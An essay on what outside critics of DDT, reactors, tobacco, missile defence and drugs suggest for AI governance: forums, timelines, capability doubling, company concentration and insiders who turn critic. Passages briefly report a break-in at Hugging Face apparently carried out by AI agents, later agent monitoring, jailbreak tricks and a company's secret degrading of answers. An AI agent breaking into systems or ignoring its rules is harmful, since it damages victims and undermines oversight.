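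In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a review by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner of 88 cases cited as false alarms. They found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a danger that did not exist. In most of the others the danger was real, scientists still disagreed, or nobody had regulated anything. Hansen and Tickner favour early action, and their count leaves out real dangers whose remedies did harm, so it would not include the German reactor closures or South Africa's change of insecticide.

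## Which sources of influence carry over to AI

Critics could be right and still have little influence. Bo Lundberg, the Swedish aviation expert whose article got William Shurcliff interested in sonic booms, had denounced supersonic airliners for years with little apparent effect. In the late 1960s the new environmental movement made the aircraft a symbol of everything it opposed, and found that Lundberg and others had already gathered the evidence against them.

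Primack and von Hippel used this example in *When Outsiders Can Be Effective* to illustrate one of five conditions that, in their view, decided the hard fights, where billions of dollars were at stake:

- Timeliness: the public already cares about something related.
- Personal and obvious danger: people can see how the technology might hurt them.
- A suitable forum: a court or hearing will take up questions that are too technical for a public campaign.
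- Local disputes: a few scientists can meet the mayor and get good press coverage, and the argument can spread from there.
- Credibility: people have some reason to believe the critics over the government's experts.

### The conditions tested against the cases

Primack and von Hippel wanted outsiders to succeed, and wrote partly to recruit more of them. They decided to write their book after a news story about their 1970 study of science advisers reached the front page of the *National Enquirer*, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *A Scientist in the Public Square*. Von Hippel also organised the American Physical Society's 1974 study of reactor safety (*Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control*, 2021). He later used that study as one of three examples when he argued that outside review of government analysis was feasible and could have an important impact (von Hippel, 1981). He may have been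 right, but he was judging a project he had set up.

Timeliness is the hardest condition to test, because anyone explaining a successful campaign can find some public mood that helped it. Opponents of missile defence benefited from anger about the Pentagon's cost overruns and the Vietnam War. Doll and Hill had no such help when they linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, since most men smoked.

Smoking also complicates the condition about danger. Few dangers were more personal than a smoker's risk of lung cancer, yet most smokers kept smoking. Non-smokers faced a much smaller risk from other people's smoke, but they persuaded many town councils to restrict smoking. People seem to react most strongly to a danger that someone else imposes on them. Primack and von Hippel also specified a danger to "members of the middle or upper class public". The DDT ban fits this uncomfortably well, since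 it protected birds that many well-off people cared about but left farm workers handling a more poisonous chemical.

The cases most strongly support the need for a forum. Opponents of DDT and of the AEC's cooling rule had hearings at which experts had to answer questions. The epidemiologists had no such hearings and waited decades for strong rules. Local disputes helped the critics of missile defence, DDT, reactors and second-hand smoke, but hardly mattered for medicines, which carry the same risks everywhere. But the Colorado scientists who exposed the nerve-gas bombs near Denver at first found it easier to get into the national press than into local papers.

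All the critics needed credibility, and they often got it from the other side's staff or documents. Primack and von Hippel gave scientists two rules for keeping it. A specialist who supports a political position should state the technical grounds and be as accurate in public statements as in scientific work.

### How long the cases took

The table counts the years from the first strong outside evidence to the first binding limit, or to the nearest equivalent.

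| Case | Critics' main lever | Source of their evidence | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic energy | Publicity, and a government that needed physicists | Their own work on the bomb | 1945 | 1946, civilian commission | Under 1 |
| Underground nuclear tests | Cooperation with Soviet scientists | Their own seismic measurements | 1986 | 1990, US ratified the 1974 limit | 4 |
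| Smoking (US) | Official reports, then lawsuits | Patients and death records | 1950 | 1966, warning label; 1971, broadcast advertising ban | 16; 21 |
| DDT | The right to sue | Wildlife research | 1962 | 1972, ban on most uses | 10 |
| Missile defence | Publicity and votes in Congress | Published physics | 1968 | 1972, treaty | 4 |
| Supersonic airliner | Publicity and votes in Congress | Government tests and reports | 1967 | 1971, end of funding | 4 |
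| Reactor cooling | Questioning witnesses at hearings | The AEC's own research | 1971 | 1973, final rule | 2½ |
| Vioxx | Publicity, with little effect | Trial data released by the FDA | 2001 | 2004, Merck withdrew it | 3 |
| Avandia | Publicity | Trial results on the company's register | 2007 | 2010, restrictions (later lifted) | 3 |
| Tamiflu | Publicity | The company's study reports | 2009 | 2014, European policy on publishing reports | 5 |

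The starting dates are judgement calls. Counting from the eggshell research of the late 1960s instead of *Silent Spring* would make the count for DDT about half as long. Some of the limits also achieved little. The 1966 cigarette label was weak, and the 1973 cooling rule only tightened a rule the AEC had issued before the critics published their first report.

Critics got the quickest results when the government already had a decision to make. Congress had to choose who would run the wartime atomic plants, and it voted on money for missile defence and the airliner nearly every year. The AEC had dozens of licences to decide on. Companies needed no permission to sell cigarettes, and limits on cigarettes took longest. AI is more like cigarettes in this respect, because in most places a developer needs no licence to train a model, use it internally or sell it.

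Even so, AI's critics have not waited unusually long. The Future of Life Institute published its open letter in March 2023, and California's first law on frontier AI took effect less than three years later, in January 2026. But the law mainly requires developers to disclose information and does not limit what they can build.

### What two years would mean for AI

The AEC's cooling hearings opened in January 1972 and its final rule came at the end of December 1973, about 24 months later. METR measures AI progress by the longest task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete about half the time. If that length doubles every four months, it doubles six times in 24 months, and

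2^(24 ÷ 4) = 2^6 = 64.

If the best model at the start of the hearings could do a task that takes a person one hour, the best model at the end could do one that takes 64 hours, or more than a week and a half of full-time work. By then, most people would have stopped using the model that experts had testified about at the start.

The doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete is uncertain, and small changes in it make a large difference. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days since 2024, which would multiply task length by nearly 300 over two years. The doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, which would multiply task length by about 11 over the same period. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at about four months.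 The best models are also now beyond the range that METR's test measures reliably, which ends at 16 hours according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026), so nobody can be sure that the latest models are still on the trend.

Even a precise figure would only illustrate the problem, because a model that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. An official hearing on AI might also be much shorter than one that covered every large reactor in the country.

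Still, some proposals are already out of date. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, says in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed amount of training computation, would have demands that nobody could use today. Leicht thinks small expert groups can change their demands quickly but mass movements cannot, because members of a mass movement see a change as a betrayal.

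This is a good argument against tying a campaign to one technical number. The reactor critics got such a number, and it lasted because the metal in the fuel rods changed little from year to year. The argument is weaker against demands about how companies behave, since whether a developer monitors its agents or lets outsiders read its incident records will matter just as much for the next model.

Critics also sometimes benefit from how quickly AI companies can change their practices. OpenAI tightened its monitoring within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face, whereas a utility could not redesign a half-built reactor in a month.

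### Which conditions AI meets

AI is a timely issue. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), and 38% were optimistic or excited. By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were themselves calling for a slower pace. Leicht credits public opposition with persuading 99 senators in 2025 to drop the plan to block state AI laws.

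The danger from AI is much less obvious. People who campaigned for seat belts could count road deaths, and could move on to speed limits or car design when they won one demand. Leicht points out that nobody can watch the risk of an AI catastrophe go down. The public worries more about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, and he expects a mass movement to drift towards those subjects. However, no individual can avoid the effects of AI on society the way a smoker can give up cigarettes, so AI is more like second-hand smoke.

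Incidents can make the danger easier to see. The break-in at Hugging Face gave critics a specific event to point to, with a known date, victim and number of agents. Three Mile Island did far more than any report to change opinion about reactors, but that took an accident that made people fear for their own safety. Critics cannot plan for such an accident, and waiting for one is a poor strategy if the first could be very serious.

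AI critics have few forums. AI has no licensing hearings where they could intervene to hold up a licence, so they have little power to cause delay. Courts are the main alternative, but only the state decides whether to continue California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Local disputes about AI mostly concern data centres, where developers train and run their models. Residents object to the noise and to the electricity and water the centres use, and a council can sometimes refuse permission. But a company can build elsewhere, as the Army did when it moved its missiles from the suburbs, and blocking one data centre doesn't make any model safer.

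AI critics can gain credibility by citing the warnings developers publish about their own models, much as the Union of Concerned Scientists gained credibility from the AEC. But critics' funding is a weakness. According to Leicht, senior officials in the Trump administration track which groups share the same few AI safety donors, and readily dismiss advice they can trace to those donors. He worries that officials would start dismissing ordinary voters too if critics organised a movement from above. He recommends groups with a narrow focus and their own members, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned against AI-generated images of child abuse.

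### Few companies, few computers

Shurcliff ran a national campaign from his house, but training one of the best AI models costs billions of dollars. Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the universities that made many of the discoveries behind these models can no longer afford to work on the most advanced ones. He wants governments, companies and donors to pay for a shared research centre with enough computing power for independent scientists, though he concedes that it would not match the budgets of the largest companies.

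Outsiders can still test the models that companies sell, though at some legal risk. Terms of service often forbid the tests that safety researchers run, and companies can ban researchers who break the terms. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for independent testers. Developers also disclose little about how they reduce risks and how people use their models. A 2024 index of openness gave 14 large developers average scores of 31% and 15% on these two topics.

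Open models, which anyone can download and examine, partly make up for this. If the best of them are only a few months behind the closed ones, a researcher can study much the same behaviour a little later. That helps most with dangers that many models share, such as tricks that make chatbots ignore their rules. It helps much less with a model that a company uses only internally, or with how the company supervises it.

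Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have to follow safety rules whether or not they ever release a product. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that AI companies' internal use of their systems needs oversight as well. Without it, critics depend on the company or its staff to find out what happened. Worried staff help critics, as they did at Oak Ridge. Ford's group was surprised to find allies there, but AI's critics have known from the start that they have allies inside the companies, because many of those allies signed public letters.

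Because there are few companies, critics also have fewer people to persuade. In 2026 researchers learned that Anthropic could secretly make its model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a rival system. They protested, and Anthropic gave up the policy. Konwinski objects that the company should never have thought the decision was its own. Still, the protest worked quickly because the researchers were customers and had one company to complain to. Being few can also help companies resist critics. The American cigarette makers were few enough to agree on a joint campaign of doubt in 1954 and to sign a joint settlement in 1998.

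Governments, at least, may gain influence over AI from the concentration of chipmaking. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several compare advanced chips to the uranium and plutonium in bombs, because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controls on chips cannot take back a trained model once someone releases it. Outside critics could not control chips themselves, but they could press governments to do so.

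### Rivalry between states

Officials can answer almost any call for limits by saying that China will not follow them. Nuclear history gives this answer some support. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946, partly because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Some of the scholars in Hatz's review conclude that countries will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one side's advantage. They note that the superpowers agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only after each could destroy the other.

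But critics sometimes won despite rivalry. Kennedy had justified an American supersonic airliner by pointing to Concorde, and Congress cancelled the project while Concorde was still in flight tests. Opponents of missile defence argued that an American system would make the Soviets build more missiles, so competition was a reason to stop. AI critics can make a similar argument. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a race is especially dangerous when the competitors are close together. Spending on safety can also increase the risk in this model, because it encourages companies to release less mature systems sooner.

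Critics can also check how close the race is. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders warns against racing an imagined rival, and suggests that the Allies might have learned sooner that Germany was not close to a bomb. But secrecy makes such checks hard for outsiders, who cannot easily contradict a government that says it has classified evidence of a rival's progress.

Rivals can cooperate on safety, though it is easier when the technology is simple. Hatz cites Ding's study of American attempts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more each side had to reveal about its own systems, and the more trust they needed. Experts from rival countries can agree on red lines for AI without revealing much, but they would have to reveal much more to verify compliance.

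### Tobacco in California's AI report

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and asked a group of academics for advice. In their report, Bommasani and colleagues drew partly on the history of smoking. They argued that cigarette companies knew more about the risks than the public did, hid what they knew and drowned out independent research. As a result, rules came late, and the companies eventually had to pay in court. They also noted that a proposed South Dakota law would have put a skull and crossbones on cigarette packs, before Congress required a weaker label and barred states from requiring their own. Opponents of a federal law that would override state AI rules could cite this example.

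They concluded that AI companies should have to disclose what they know and that outsiders should be able to check it. They wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and independent testers, and a system for reporting incidents. SB 53, which became law later in 2025, included whistleblower protections and incident reporting but gave outside testers no legal protection.

The comparison with tobacco is loose in places. Hidden company research was only part of why tobacco control took so long. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. Some commenters on their draft went further, saying that AI companies cooperate much more, by publishing safety reports and inviting outsiders to attack their models. The comment is fair, and no cigarette company of the 1950s warned customers that its product might be catastrophic, but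 AI companies still choose what to put in the warnings they publish.

Bommasani and colleagues also discuss oil companies, which better match the argument about knowledge. Exxon's scientists' forecasts of global warming proved 63 to 83% accurate, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the subject was. Understanding the danger did not give its researchers control over what the company said.

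### Building the technology or criticising it

Some people who fear advanced AI have concluded that they need to build it. They argue that only developers have the models, computers and staff to discover what can go wrong, and that outsiders would always be commenting on last year's systems. They also argue that a leading company can set an example for its rivals. Bommasani and colleagues agree that the leading companies know the most about their models' abilities and risks.

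There is some evidence for the second half of this argument. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI followed the same day. In an older example, Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, which showed other car makers that it could be done. But much of the industry opposed a legal requirement, and the United States did not make belts compulsory in new cars until 1968. Outsiders helped to bring that about. By then Ralph Nader had published a best-selling attack on car makers, and Congress had given the federal government the power to set safety standards.

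The argument against building AI is that doing so makes people less able to judge it. Saunders worked for three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for systems more intelligent than people. He thinks people who have spent years building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about how it might fail, because it is hard to do both. Others add that founders and staff have money at stake, and that each new company increases the competition it was meant to restrain. Saunders describes a race as any situation in which people justify a harmful step by saying it is better that they win than someone else. An AI company founded to be safer is especially likely to reason this way.

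Saunders's own experience includes evidence for both sides. OpenAI was drafting its preparedness framework, the policy that ranks how dangerous its models are. The draft did not say whether the company would release a model in the worst category, "Critical", and a senior executive asked, in effect, whether it might sometimes want to. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release models in the top two categories unless it could lower the risk. No outsider could have made that argument, because no outsider had seen the draft. But the chief executive kept the main say over whether a model was safe enough, and many or all of those who had objected later left. In September 2026 OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cyberattacks and began releasing it two days later, but only a small group of testers got its full abilities in that area. Whether that kept the commitment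 depends on how well the limits work.

The physicists who built the atomic bomb are the closest historical case to people who join an AI company out of fear. Many joined because they were afraid that Hitler would get the weapon first. Afterwards they had a large say in who would control atomic energy at home, which supports the case for building. But they had almost no say in how the government used the bomb. Leo Szilard and others signed a petition asking President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using it, but it never reached him, and General Groves looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the law. Joseph Rotblat left the project once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb, and later ran the Pugwash conferences.

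In the other cases, outsiders usually learned enough without building anything. The epidemiologists never worked for a cigarette company. Bethe and Garwin used published physics to explain how to defeat Sentinel, though both also had inside knowledge from advising the government. Kendall and Ford taught themselves reactor cooling and then relied on Oak Ridge scientists who knew far more. The critics of Vioxx and Tamiflu lacked data, but getting it would not have required making a drug.

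This evidence favours access over building, but it has limits. Nobody in these histories founded a tobacco, pesticide or reactor company to make the industry safer, so the record can't show how that would have gone. It also misses quiet successes inside companies, because an engineer who persuades a manager to fix a fault rarely leaves a public trace. AI changes faster than cigarettes did, so outsiders will find it harder to keep up without help from people who work on the newest models.

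Moving from insider to outside critic is not always easy. Saunders had planned to leave OpenAI quietly to avoid making trouble for colleagues who thought it was worth staying. He decided to speak publicly after he received an exit agreement that made keeping his shares conditional on his silence.
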